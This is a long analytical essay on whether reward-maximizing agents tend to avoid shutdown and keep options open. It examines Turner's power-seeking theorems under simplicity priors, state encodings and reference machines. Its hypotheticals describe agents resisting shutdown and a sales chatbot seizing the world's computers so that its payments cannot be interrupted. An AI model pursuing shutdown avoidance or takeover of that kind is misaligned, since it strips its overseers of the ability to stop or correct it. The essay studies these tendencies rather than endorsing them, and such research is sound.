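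Tadaki proves that the sum of the weights over all objects is finite if $b$ is at least 1 and infinite if $b$ is between 0 and 1. The standard prior is therefore the shallowest of these weightings that one can rescale to sum to 1. *Chaitin's Omega and an Algorithmic Phase Transition* (2019) treats this boundary as the critical point of a phase transition. The analogy comes from statistical mechanics, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. A program's length takes the place of energy, and $1/b$ takes the place of temperature. *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory* (2008) credits Calude and Stay with pointing out this correspondence.

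With $b$ above 1, the objects with a complexity near $n$ have a combined weight of about $2^{-(b-1)n-K(n)}$ before rescaling. The factor $2^{-(b-1)n}$ makes the tail fall exponentially, so the average complexity is finite. This factor halves with every additional bit when $b = 2$, but only every 100 bits when $b = 1.01$, so programs of a few hundred bits still have appreciable weight in the second case.

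The minimum share for shutdown survives, but it changes in size. Let $k_0$ be the description length of the simplest reward function. Each weight $2^{-bK(R)}$ is at most $2^{-(b-1)k_0}$ times $2^{-K(R)}$, so their sum is at most $2^{-(b-1)k_0}$. A reward function with a $k$-bit description therefore has a share of at least

$$2^{-k}\cdot 2^{-(b-1)(k-k_0)}.$$

If the reward for shutdown takes 10 more bits than the simplest reward function, going from $b = 1$ to $b = 2$ lowers this bound by a factor of 1,024. The bound still doesn't depend on the number of endings. Steeper weights also weaken the permutation guarantee for option-preserving reward functions, since each bit that a permutation adds reduces the weight by a larger factor.

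The next table gives shutdown's share in the toy environment when shutdown has label 1 and the label's code length replaces $K$.

| $b$ | Gamma code | Delta code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1/2 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 95.4% |

With $b = 1/2$, the gamma code gives the same total weight to the labels of each length from 1 to 20 digits, so shutdown gets 1/20. In an environment whose labels have up to $D$ digits, it gets $1/D$, which shrinks towards zero as the environment grows. So if the weights fall slowly enough with length, no positive minimum share holds for environments of every size.

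For complete tables of rewards, the transition at $b = 1$ is sharp. The patternless 8-bit tables have a combined weight of about $2^{(1-b)n - bK(n)}$, where $n$ is 8,388,600. With $b = 0.99$, the first term in the exponent is about 83,886, so these tables far outweigh the short programs, and the hub is optimal almost regardless of what the short programs reward. With $b = 1.01$, that term is about $-83{,}886$, so the patternless tables are negligible, and whether shutdown is likely to be optimal depends on what the short programs reward.

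## What the simplest reward functions make optimal

The shortest reward programs are few enough that one can check typical cases by hand.

An average-reward agent in the toy environment compares $R(S)$, the reward in shutdown, with the highest reward among the endings behind the hub. Negating $R$ turns the lowest-reward ending into the highest-reward one, so classifying $R$ and $-R$ together is convenient.

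- If shutdown pays more than every ending behind the hub, $R$ favors shutdown and $-R$ favors the hub. If it pays less than all of them, $R$ favors the hub and $-R$ favors shutdown.
- If some endings behind the hub pay more than shutdown and others pay less, both $R$ and $-R$ favor the hub.
- If shutdown ties for the highest reward and some other ending pays less, $R$ makes both first actions optimal and $-R$ favors the hub. If it ties for the lowest and some other ending pays more, $R$ favors the hub and $-R$ makes both optimal.
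- If all endings pay the same, $R$ and $-R$ both make every first action optimal.

A reward function therefore favors shutdown only if shutdown is an outlier that pays more than anything else the agent could settle in.

### An inventory of short programs

In this example, the shutdown state is labeled 733,412, or 10110011000011100100 in binary, and the 20 binary digits of each state's label are the readings of 20 on-off sensors. The program lengths in the table are invented. They assume that the machine has the environment's description available, so a program can refer to the shutdown state by its position, and that negation adds one bit to a program's length.

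| Reward function | Bits | Optimal first action | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 2 | either | none |
| 1 in shutdown, 0 elsewhere | 5 | shutdown | no other ending pays 1 |
| its negation | 6 | hub | every other ending pays more |
| 1 in the start state, 0 elsewhere | 5 | either | the agent can't stay in or return to the start |
| its negation | 6 | either | the same |
| Reading of the last sensor | 5 | hub | it reads 0 in shutdown and 1 in some other endings |
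| its negation | 6 | either | some endings behind the hub also read 0 |
| Number of sensors that read 1 | 5 | hub | shutdown has 9, and another ending has 20 |
| its negation | 6 | hub | some other endings have only 1 |

Small changes to the environment alter several rows. If the start state has a reward of 1 and the agent can wait there, waiting forever becomes the only optimal behavior. The agent could still reach every ending but never does, so it preserves its options without seeking power in any ordinary sense. If the agent can't wait but can return from the hub to the start, it can alternate between the two for an average reward of 1/2 per step. Shutdown gives 0, so the same reward function now makes going to the hub better than shutting down.

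For sensors, the result depends on whether both readings occur behind the hub. In the toy environment, both readings of all 20 sensors occur there, wherever the shutdown label is. Of the 40 reward functions that give reward for one reading of one sensor, 20 strictly favor the hub, 20 make both actions optimal, and none favors shutdown. A power light that is on in every ending behind the hub and off in shutdown doesn't meet this condition, so a reward for the light being on favors the hub, and the negated reward favors shutdown.

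A forum discussion of Turner's theorems centered on a sensor bit of this kind. A robot moves through a room with a vase, and one bit of the state records whether the vase is broken. Turner suggested that optimal policies would tend not to break the vase, because breaking it gives up options. A critic replied that flipping the bit turns every reward function that favors an intact vase into one that favors a broken vase, and that all the others favor neither. Turner then narrowed his claim to say that most agents would not break the vase *immediately*, because a robot that leaves the vase alone can still break it later.

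For the two one-bit reward functions, the optimal first action depends on discounting. A robot that maximizes average reward can break the vase now or in an hour with the same result if the broken vase gives reward 1, but must leave it alone if the intact vase does. Leaving the vase alone on the first step is therefore optimal in both cases, and it is the only optimal first action when the intact vase is rewarded. With a discount rate below 1, each step of delay reduces the total discounted reward, so a robot rewarded for the broken vase breaks it as soon as it can. The two reward functions then make opposite actions optimal, and their programs differ in length by about one negation.

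A count or its negation favors shutdown when shutdown has the lowest or highest count of any ending. If all 20 sensors read 0 after shutdown, and every other ending has at least one sensor that reads 1, the count favors the hub and its negation favors shutdown. Penalties for energy use, movement or noise have this form, because a machine that is off uses no energy, doesn't move and makes no noise. Negated counts may therefore be a more common source of simple option-closing rewards than programs that mention shutdown directly.

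### Constant rewards and ties

A constant reward function is the clearest case of a degenerate reward because it makes every policy optimal. The start-state reward is degenerate in the toy environment for the same reason. With a waiting action, it is degenerate in a different way, because the agent can get the maximum reward just by waiting.

If rewards are drawn IID from a continuous distribution, two endings have exactly the same reward with probability zero, so how one counts ties makes no difference. Under a simplicity prior, it can matter a lot, because a constant reward function makes all endings tie and takes very few bits to specify. Its weight also doesn't depend on how many endings the environment has.

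In the table above, a 2-bit program has a weight of 16/64, a 5-bit program 2/64 and a 6-bit program 1/64. The four reward functions that make both actions optimal have a total weight of 20/64. The four that make only the hub optimal have a total of 6/64, and the one that makes only shutdown optimal has 2/64. If these nine were the only reward functions, the share for the option-preserving action would depend on how ties are counted, as follows.

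| Treatment of ties | Share for going to the hub |
|---|---|
| Count them as favoring the hub | 26/28, or 93% |
| Count them as not favoring it | 6/28, or 21% |
| Give half to each action | 16/28, or 57% |
| Leave them out | 6/8, or 75% |

The power-seeking literature uses more than one of these conventions. Optimality probability counts a tie in favor of both actions, so here it is 93 percent for the hub and 79 percent for shutdown. The function Optimal in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) does the same, returning 1 for any set of outcomes that attains the maximum. But Turner and Tadepalli count only strict preferences, not ties, when they define what holds for most of an orbit.

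Because the orbit theorems leave out ties, they hold only trivially for constant reward functions. A constant reward function is the only member of its orbit and strictly favors neither action, so the requirement that at least $n$ times as many members favor the hub as favor shutdown becomes $0 \ge n \times 0$. This is true for every $n$ and remains true if the two actions are swapped.

Permutations and sign changes don't help either, because both turn a constant reward function into a constant one. Turner's bound for the simplicity prior compares the probability of reward functions that strictly favor power-seeking with the probability of those that favor a fixed alternative. It doesn't limit the probability of ties. If constant reward functions had 99 percent of the prior probability, the bound would constrain only how the remaining 1 percent is divided. So even if the constant in the bound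 were small, the bound would not show that power-seeking reward functions have a substantial absolute probability.

Splitting ties equally assumes a particular way of choosing at random. An indifferent agent that picks its first action by a coin flip shuts down half the time. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a rule that ignores rewards and picks each terminal state with equal probability. In the toy environment, an agent with a constant reward that follows this rule shuts down about once in a million runs. If all the ties in the table are broken by choosing at random among the best endings, the hub gets almost exactly the 93 percent that it gets when ties count in its favor. A third agent might always take the first action on its list. All three agents have the same reward function, so what each one does depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

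### Degenerate explanations of a given policy

Constant rewards also appear in a theorem from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$. A policy $\pi$ describes everything the person would do, and the pair $(p, R)$ fits $\pi$ if $p$ turns $R$ into $\pi$. The planner need not maximize reward, since people make systematic mistakes.

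Three pairs fit any policy whatever.

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The planner outputs $\pi$ for every reward function, and the reward is 0 everywhere.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for obedience.** The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function $R_\pi$ pays 1 for the action that $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for any other.
- **The same pair with both signs reversed.** The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is $-R_\pi$.

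By the theorem, all three are among the simplest pairs that fit $\pi$. In the proof, applying the planner to the reward in any fitting pair gives a program for $\pi$, so no fitting pair is much simpler than $\pi$. Each of the three pairs can also be built from $\pi$ with a few instructions. In a language where these operations take at most $c$ bits, each degenerate pair is therefore at most $c$ bits longer than the simplest pair that fits.

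If $c$ is 20, a degenerate pair may still be a million times less probable than the simplest one. The conclusion that simplicity leads to degenerate explanations also requires that the pair people would consider reasonable be considerably longer than the simplest one, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to account for the strength of each human bias, for example why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, so choosing one explanation takes information that the behavior doesn't contain.

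A critic on a forum objected that this shows only that the reasonable pair is complicated. Human behavior is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might combine a reasonable planner with a reasonable reward function. The critic drew an analogy to physics, where one could "explain" the history of the universe by putting all of it into the initial conditions and leaving the laws empty. Few people conclude that simplicity is therefore useless for finding physical laws. Armstrong replied that a reasonable pair contains information about which actions are mistakes, which degenerate pairs can omit. Whether this extra information takes more than $c$ bits remains open, so the conclusion about what simplicity would select is less well supported than the theorem, which is on firm ground.

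The power-seeking question fixes the planner as a maximizer and varies the reward function, with no policy to fit. Zero reward did so well before because the indifferent planner supplied all of the behavior, and every competing planner-reward pair had to contain about as much information. That reason doesn't apply here. Zero reward is still simple, but this follows directly from the short length of a program that returns 0. The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent which visibly pursues something probably has a constant reward function.

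The obedience reward depends on actions, so it is generally unavailable when rewards depend only on states. If rewards may depend on actions, every simple policy is optimal for a simple reward function. In the toy environment, "always take the first action" and "always take the second action" have descriptions of similar length, and one of them shuts the agent down. At discount rates below 1, their obedience rewards strictly favor different first actions, and the number of endings behind the hub has no effect on their weights. Under average reward, the agent can disobey on the first step and obey ever after without losing anything, so both first actions are optimal for both reward functions.

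### Simple goals that someone wrote down

Rohin Shah used a version of the obedience reward to argue that rationality alone doesn't make an agent pursue goals. For any policy, one can define a utility function that assigns a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes given the history so far, and the policy maximizes it. Even a robot that only twitches therefore maximizes some utility function. However, Shah expected goal-directed behavior from an agent that explicitly represents its utility function and maximizes its expectation. He argued that such a function must be relatively simple, and that simple utility functions seem particularly likely to lead to goal-directed behavior. Turner later quoted this remark alongside his own theorem on the simplicity prior.

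The twitching robot shows why explicit representation could matter. If random numbers drive its motors, the robot does nothing to keep itself running, and breaking down is just part of its behavior. In the discussion of Shah's argument, a reader pointed out that an agent trying to twitch as much as possible in the future might want to avoid breaking down and to gain control of resources. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent with that aim would be a threat. The number of twitches is a feature count, which is 0 for a robot that is switched off. So a short program that counts twitches rewards staying on, unlike the utility function that merely describes the random twitching.

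The inventory partly supports Shah's expectation. Three of its nine reward functions, the two counts and the reading of the last sensor, make the agent steer towards particular endings behind the hub. But ties have most of the weight, mostly because the constant has the shortest program. Turner himself suspected that very simple reward functions other than constants would often make both actions optimal. Shah's claim is more plausible for functions that somebody chose to write down, since few people would build an agent to maximize a constant, but this depends on designers' choices rather than program length.

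Being explicit also doesn't make a function simple under the prior. A table of a million patternless rewards fits in a computer's memory, but its description is millions of bits long. And goal-directed behavior need not preserve options, since an agent that maximizes a reward for shutdown goes straight to shutdown. If Shah is right, ties have less weight than the inventory suggests, but the ratio of the hub's weight to shutdown's could still be anything.

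The inventory is also relevant to the forum argument that power-seeking reward functions are simpler than those that capture what humans want. The original version permuted a very simple reward function, so it required the permutation to have a short description. The 5-bit count of sensors strictly favors the hub without any permutation, and hardly anyone expects a specification of human values to be that short. If the shortest such specification takes 1,000 bits, the count gets $2^{995}$ times as much weight.

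This is a good argument that simple goals are unlikely to be human goals, but it doesn't show whether they favor the hub or shutdown. The 5-bit reward for shutdown is simpler than human values by exactly as much as the count is. Reward functions that capture human values would also usually favor the hub, because an agent has to be running to be much use to anyone. The comparison is therefore mostly about which endings an agent would choose after keeping its options open.

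### Requiring competent behavior

One way to break these ties is to consider only goals that produce competent behavior, but whether this removes the degenerate cases depends on how competence is defined. One standard measure is regret, the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the agent's own. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the indifferent planner with zero reward has zero regret, because no policy can do better than 0. The greedy planner with the obedience reward also has zero regret. A low-regret test therefore rejects only the pair with reversed signs.

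Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should have comparable complexity. That would exclude all three pairs. But one could divide the states into two groups by some simple rule, then use the indifferent planner in one group and the obedience reward in the other. This could split the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion.

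A more direct test counts only reward functions under which at least one policy does worse than another. This excludes constant rewards, which some formal models of power-seeking exclude from the outset. In the toy environment, it also excludes the two start-state rewards. Nine of the 28 units of weight in the inventory remain. Of that remaining weight, 67 percent is on rewards that strictly favor the hub, 22 percent is on rewards that favor shutdown, and 11 percent is on the negated sensor reading, which makes both optimal.

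One could also ask that the goal be hard to achieve by accident. Consider an agent that flips a coin for its first action and, if it reaches the hub, picks one of the endings there at random. Its chances of ending up with the highest possible reward vary widely:

- 1/2 for the shutdown reward and 1/2 for its negation,
- about 1/4 for the last sensor and 3/4 for its negation,
- about 1 in 2 million for the count of sensors and 1 in 100,000 for its negation.

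If we treat a goal as showing competence only when random behavior achieves it less than one time in ten, the two counts are the only goals left. Both favor the hub, so the share in favor of keeping options open rises to 100 percent.

But this test comes close to assuming the result. It requires the agent to pick out a rare outcome among many, and in the toy environment only the hub leads to many outcomes. If the off switch were instead at the end of a long maze, where a wandering agent almost never found it, a reward for shutdown would pass the test. Reaching the switch would then show as much skill as finding the ending with 20 active sensors.

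Observed behavior can also lower the probability of a constant reward without any such rule. Suppose we see the agent settle in the ending where all 20 sensors read 1. An agent that maximizes the count always ends there. An agent with a constant reward and random tie-breaking ends there about once in 2 million runs, so the constant reward goes from eight times the weight of the count to about four millionths of it. This inference depends on knowing that the agent maximizes and how it breaks ties. If the planner is also unknown, an indifferent planner that always goes to that ending explains the observation equally well, and only its description length lowers its weight.

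## Dependence on the state encoding and the reference machine

The inventory of short programs was made for states labeled with the readings of 20 sensors and for a particular machine that runs the programs. Either the labels or the machine could have been different. The list of states determines how many endings an action leads to, so it matters even when all rearrangements of a reward function have equal weight. The machine matters only when description length determines the weights.

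### Adding a log of actions

A critic of the theorems showed that the results can depend strongly on the list of states, using an example that Turner quotes in *MDPs are not subjective*. A student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeler includes the blog's text in the state. The blog has no effect on the student's life, but different sequences of actions now always lead to different states because they produce different texts.

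The effect is visible in the small case, where a robot goes left to shutdown or right to a hub and then on to $A$ or $B$. Let the robot press one of two buttons, left or right, at each of two steps. After shutdown, the buttons still write to the log but do nothing else. Without the log there are three endings, one of which is shutdown. With the log there are four:

- shutdown, with the log "left, left",
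- shutdown, with the log "left, right",
- $A$, with the log "right, left",
- $B$, with the log "right, right".

If rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1, and the robot maximizes average reward, the probability that shutdown is optimal rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The POWER of the state after going left rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the same as the hub's.

A longer log turns the environment into a regular tree, in which every state leads to the same number of new states. Both halves of the tree have the same shape, so shutting down no longer reduces the agent's options. In an endless tree, all states have the same POWER under IID rewards. The theorems require a finite tree, in which all states at the same depth have the same POWER, so neither action ever leads to more POWER than the other.

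Such a log can be present without anyone adding it. The critic pointed out that if an environment is deterministic and its laws are time-reversible, one can in principle run events backwards from the complete state and recover every action, except where actions have exactly the same effect. Turner later agreed, but noted that the argument requires the agent to observe the complete state. An agent that observes only part of it can arrive at the same observation by different routes.

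Turner also objected that the added log is unusual because it keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent has been blown up. A destroyed robot can't influence a security camera's recording, so the usual arguments for staying alive apply in that case. The critic replied that the robot could be locked in a box instead of destroyed. Its movements inside the box would still change the complete state of the world, although it would be about as powerless as a dead robot.

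### Sensors and the choice of interface

Turner used to think that the theorems depend on subjective modeling decisions, but he rejects this view in *MDPs are not subjective*. A policy takes an observation and returns an action. The agent's design determines what an observation contains, such as a camera image or a game screen, and what the actions are, such as numbers sent to motors. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, the agent's design and the workings of the environment together determine the MDP.

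Turner gives the example of a Pac-Man game in which a red ghost can kill the player immediately. Someone might claim that the resulting "game over" state is really "5 googolplex" different states, where a googolplex is 10 to the power of $10^{100}$. Under equal weights, nearly every reward function would then make immediate death optimal. Turner answers that this claim is about the agent's encoding and is false. To distinguish that many states, the agent would need observations of about $3 \times 10^{100}$ bits, while a color image with a million pixels has about 24 million. The claim also implies that someone could, in theory, specify reward functions that treat all these variants differently.

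The condition on the next observation excludes some obvious encodings, such as a single image of a moving ball. The image doesn't show where the ball is going, so the next image depends on earlier ones too. A common remedy is to include several past images in the state, which makes the state partly a log again.

Adam Shimi, commenting on Turner's post, agreed with the conclusion but not with the reasons. He argued that choosing the interface is a modeling decision. A designer could give Pac-Man only three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and survival. Each action then leads to a single ending, so avoiding the ghost is not power-seeking. Shimi expected practical considerations to exclude the extremes, because an agent with three states would play badly and a model with a complete log would be needlessly complicated. He didn't think there was one correct encoding, but he expected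 the reasonable ones to be similar enough to leave the power-seeking results unchanged.

Turner replied that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. To predict what agents will do, one needs the dynamics of the environment, beliefs about which designs people will use, and beliefs about the reward functions for each design. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would matter little in practice, but he did not claim that it would.

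Turner's reply makes the encoding an empirical question, but uncertainty about the answer can have large effects. Suppose we are 90 percent confident that an agent in the toy environment has no log, and think there is a 10 percent chance of a log that gives both first actions equally many endings. With equal weights, shutdown is optimal with probability

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}575} + 0.1 \times \frac12 \approx 5\%,$$

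where it was about one in a million without the log. Nearly all of the 5 percent comes from the design that we considered unlikely.

Turner and the critic also disagreed about a chatbot that sells things. If the state is all the text so far, and the chatbot can keep writing after the customer leaves, the states form a regular tree, and both agreed that POWER is then constant. The critic then considered a state that lists the location of every atom on an Earth-like planet, where the chatbot's text appears at each step. If the reward is the customer's total payments, the best text might take over most of the world's computers so that nobody can interrupt the payments. Turner answered that this example involves only one reward function and doesn't show a tendency across most reward functions. Events on the planet don't limit what the chatbot can write next, so the equal-weight theory predicts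 no particular tendency.

Both points can be correct, because a reward for payments is one of a vast number of functions of atom positions but has a much shorter description than most of them. The critic suggested weighting reward functions by how likely we are to encounter an agent that pursues them, probably with a simplicity prior. Turner also expected agents to seek power in practice because people give them structured goals, and mentioned a simplicity prior as a first approximation.

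### Rewards that ignore the log and rewards that read it

Every reward function of the original environment has a counterpart that ignores the log and has the same optimal behavior. If the label lists the situation and the log separately, a program for the original reward function needs only a few extra instructions to skip the log. Drawing rewards IID from a continuous distribution gives these counterparts probability zero, because states that differ only in their logs almost never get equal rewards. The simplicity prior gives them positive probability, so the tendency to keep options open can return.

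However, short programs can also read the log. Turner pointed out that for any sequence of actions, one can write a reward function that returns 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. The critic replied that only a tiny fraction of the reward functions that depend on past actions are simple, and that under a uniform prior, specifying one that considers $n$ actions would take at least $2^n$ bits. Turner answered that rewarding a given sequence is harder without a log, and challenged the critic to find a reward over Pac-Man's states for which the optimal policy starts by circling the level counterclockwise. The critic agreed that a log makes such rewards easier to find, but did not see why the tendency should therefore disappear for most objectives under a simplicity prior.

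The critic's figure of $2^n$ bits is for an arbitrary table of rewards, while Turner's example is a program that rewards a single sequence. With two choices at each step, $n$ steps have $2^n$ possible logs, and a table of rewards of 0 and 1 needs one bit for each log, or 1,048,576 bits for 20 actions. Turner gave no figure, but for 20 actions his program needs only 20 bits for the sequence, 9 bits for its length in the Elias gamma code, and a fixed instruction.

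The critic argues that few reward functions that depend on the log are simple, but the same is true of those that ignore it, most of which are also patternless tables. The comparison depends on how much weight the simple functions of each kind have. Suppose the toy rewards, which ignore the log, and Turner's rewards for action sequences would have equal total weight if both parts of the label were equally easy to read. If reading the log takes $b$ extra bits, the rewards for action sequences have a fraction $1/(2^b+1)$ of the total weight. Half of this fraction favors shutdown if sequences beginning with left and right have equally long descriptions. The toy rewards add almost nothing to shutdown's share when its label is the patternless 733,412.

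| Extra bits needed to read the log | Shutdown's share |
|---|---|
| −10 (the log is easier to read) | 49.95% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.05% |
| 20 | 0.00005% |

When all reward functions have equal weight and the state includes the log, shutdown is optimal for about 50 percent of them. The simplicity prior therefore restores the original tendency to avoid shutdown only to the extent that depending on the log makes a reward function more complex.

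The critic considered the log a tiny part of the environment that shouldn't affect most objectives. If it were one of about a thousand objects that programs could refer to equally easily, the row for 10 bits would be roughly right. Turner answered that the log is special, whatever its size, because the state divides cleanly into a record of actions and everything else. A program can easily read a separate record, which suggests a small $b$. If the log is only implicit in the positions of atoms, a program may have to simulate physics backwards to recover the actions, which could take thousands of bits.

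Turner also argued that the chatbot's planet has the same structure as an environment whose states are lists of strings, so optimal policies must have the same tendencies in both. This is correct if all reward functions have equal weight, because equal weights don't depend on how states are labeled, but it can fail under a simplicity prior. A program that rewards payments may be short if each state's label describes the planet. If the label contains only the chatbot's strings, the program may be longer because it first has to calculate what those strings did to the planet.

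### Duplicated states under a simplicity prior

Splitting shutdown into many states need not have the same effect under a simplicity prior as under equal weights. If the toy environment has $D$ variants of shutdown, equal weights give them a total share of $D/(D+N)$. That share is about one half for a million variants and almost 1 for 5 googolplex.

Now suppose each label gives the ending first and then, for shutdown, the variant's number in a prefix code. A reward for one variant then has the weight of the original shutdown reward multiplied by the weight of the variant's number. By the Kraft inequality, the weights of the numbers sum to at most 1, so the rewards for all the variants together weigh no more than the original shutdown reward.

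This result depends on the format of the labels. Suppose instead that the variants are labeled 1 to 1,048,575 and the endings behind the hub have the next labels, which are 21 binary digits long. The hub's share is then about 5 in ten million under the gamma code and 0.2 percent under the Elias delta code.

### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits how much the reference machine can matter. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

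$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

for every object $x$. Here $c$ is the length of the longer of the two compilers that let each machine run the other's programs.

Switching from $U$ to $V$ therefore multiplies the weight of each reward function by a factor between $2^{-c}$ and $2^c$. In the worst case, every option-closing reward function becomes $c$ bits shorter and every option-preserving one becomes $c$ bits longer. If $r$ is the ratio $W_{\text{close}}/W_{\text{keep}}$ on each machine, then

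$$2^{-2c}\, r_U \le r_V \le 2^{2c}\, r_U.$$

With $c = 10$, odds that are even on one machine could be a million to one on another, in either direction. If the two compilers differ in length, the sum of their lengths replaces $2c$.

The gamma and delta codes show how changes in two description lengths combine to change the odds, although neither code is a universal machine. The labels 2 and 1,048,575 take 3 and 39 bits in gamma code, so 2 is $2^{36}$ times as probable. They take 4 and 28 bits in delta code, so 2 is $2^{24}$ times as probable. Switching from gamma to delta code adds 1 bit to the description of 2 and removes 11 bits from that of 1,048,575, which reduces the odds in favor of 2 by a factor of $2^{12}$, or 4,096.

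The constant matters much less in sequence prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that the number of errors a predictor with a simplicity prior makes on any computable sequence is at most a multiple of the sequence's description length. Changing the machine changes this bound by at most a constant, which becomes negligible if the sequence is long. Someone predicting an agent's goals before it has acted has no such sequence to learn from, so the constant keeps its full effect.

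The choice of reference machine does not affect how the results scale with the number of endings. If a program of fixed length rewards shutdown on $U$, then a program at most $c$ bits longer rewards it on $V$. Changing the machine therefore changes only the size of shutdown's minimum share.

### Shutdown at the last label

Relabeling the states of the toy environment can change the result just as much. When shutdown had label 1, its weight was 1/2 under both codes. If it has the last label, 1,048,575, its code word is 39 bits long in gamma code and 28 in delta code, so its weight falls to $2^{-39}$ or $2^{-28}$ respectively. The table gives the shares after rescaling.

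| Label of shutdown | Equal weights | Gamma code | Delta code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 1,048,575 | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ | $1.8\times10^{-12}$ | $3.9\times10^{-9}$ |

The environments in the two rows differ only in the names of their states. Both codes probably overestimate the change for this label, because 1,048,575 is $2^{20}-1$ and a universal machine can compute it from the number 20. A patternless label with 20 binary digits has the same code lengths but no such shortcut.

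For any code, the shares of all $M$ endings add up to 1, so shutdown's average share over the $M$ possible labels is exactly $1/M$, the equal-weight result. Only the first 1,023 labels give shutdown more than this average under the gamma code, and only the first 16,383 do under the delta code. Only label 1 makes shutdown at least as probable as the hub. This matches the orbit theorem for distributions, under which most relabelings of the prior favor the hub.

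Someone who knew nothing about the labels could therefore average over them and recover the equal-weight result for the toy rewards. But labels aren't usually random. For example, a programmer might well use a row of zeros, one of the simplest labels available, to represent a machine that is switched off.

Fixing the state labels by convention doesn't settle which reward functions are simple, because changing the reference machine can have the same effect as relabeling. Let $V$ run each program as $U$ does and then apply a permutation $\phi$ to the resulting reward function. Then $K_V(\phi\cdot R) = K_U(R)$ for every $R$. If $\phi$ swaps the first and last labels, the reward function for the last ending has as short a description on $V$ as the reward function for the first ending has on $U$.

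### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter studied how badly AIXI can perform when its reference machine is poorly chosen. AIXI is a theoretical agent that has a simplicity prior over environments and takes the action with the highest expected future reward under that prior. In the power-seeking question, the simplicity prior describes uncertainty about the agent's reward function instead of the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Leike and Hutter's two constructions still have close counterparts for reward functions.

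The indifference prior makes all actions equally good for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions. On the modified reference machine, every program starts with $m$ binary digits, one for each step. If a step's digit is 1, the machine replaces the agent's action with the other one before passing it to the environment. Each pattern of swaps has the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the environment receives every sequence of $m$ actions with equal probability. The agent's choices therefore don't affect its expected reward, so its behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

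The same trick applied to reward functions restores the equal-weight result. Let every program start with 20 digits that specify a number from 1 to $M$, and let the machine rotate the rewards of the $M$ endings by that number of places. All $M$ rotations of a reward function then have the same weight. If a single ending has the highest reward, exactly one rotation moves that reward to shutdown. Shutdown is therefore strictly optimal with probability at most $1/M$ under the whole simplicity prior, not just for the toy rewards. Any ordinary program still runs on this machine with 20 extra digits, which can specify a rotation by $M$ places and so leave the rewards unchanged.

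Leike and Hutter call their machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than $m$ digits and because the construction depends on $m$. The result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. The rotating machine has the same defects, since all its programs are longer than 20 digits and it is built for one particular number of endings.

The dogmatic prior instead makes AIXI follow an arbitrary computable policy $\pi$. It gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves like the original mixture while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent first deviates. Suppose the original mixture has a relative weight of 1 percent and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

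1. Following $\pi$ is worth the same under the punishing environment and the original mixture, so no observation on this path changes their relative weights.
2. Deviating is worth 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the mixture, so its expected value is less than 0.01.
3. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from following $\pi$, it never deviates and never discovers that no punishment would have followed.

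Leike and Hutter conclude that, for some universal priors, even doing nothing is almost as good as AIXI's optimal policy. Running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes only 7 extra digits in this example.

A reference machine for reward functions can be rigged to favor shutdown. Suppose the one-digit program 1 outputs the reward function for shutdown, and every ordinary program must be preceded by seven zeros. The reward function for shutdown then has a weight of at least 1/2, and all ordinary programs together have at most 1/128, so shutdown's share is at least 64/65, or about 98.5 percent. Another machine could reserve the same short program for a reward function that favors the hub. The earlier examples of rigged machines could penalize other functions by any number of bits, but 7 bits are enough to decide the result.

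### The search for a natural machine

These machines look contrived, and defining a natural machine might exclude them. Markus Müller tried to do this in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* by having universal computers emulate each other at random. After a computer reads the first digit of its program, it behaves like some other computer, so feeding it random digits produces a random walk through the set of computers. If the walk spent a stable long-run share of its time at each computer, that share could serve as the computer's probability. Contrived computers should then get little weight, since few short programs make other computers emulate them.

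Müller proved that no such distribution exists. The walk eventually leaves every computer and never returns. His proof uses computers that mostly emulate slightly modified copies of themselves, which he compares to a computer virus. Leike and Hutter describe Müller's attempt as remarkable but unsuccessful.

They also consider requiring the chosen machine and some reference machine to have short compilers for each other. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since one of its compilers takes $m$ bits. It would exclude a dogmatic prior only if the policy is complicated or the prior is extremely dogmatic. The rigged machine would be hard to exclude this way, because describing it takes little more than specifying a reward for shutdown, which can be simple. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the point that requiring short compilers leaves the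 choice of reference machine open.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration to AIXI, a partial remedy that doesn't require a natural machine. One method is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. An agent that explores can find out that a feared punishment doesn't exist. But an outside observer doesn't learn the agent's reward function from this exploration, and the observer's choice of machine still determines the prior probability of each reward function.

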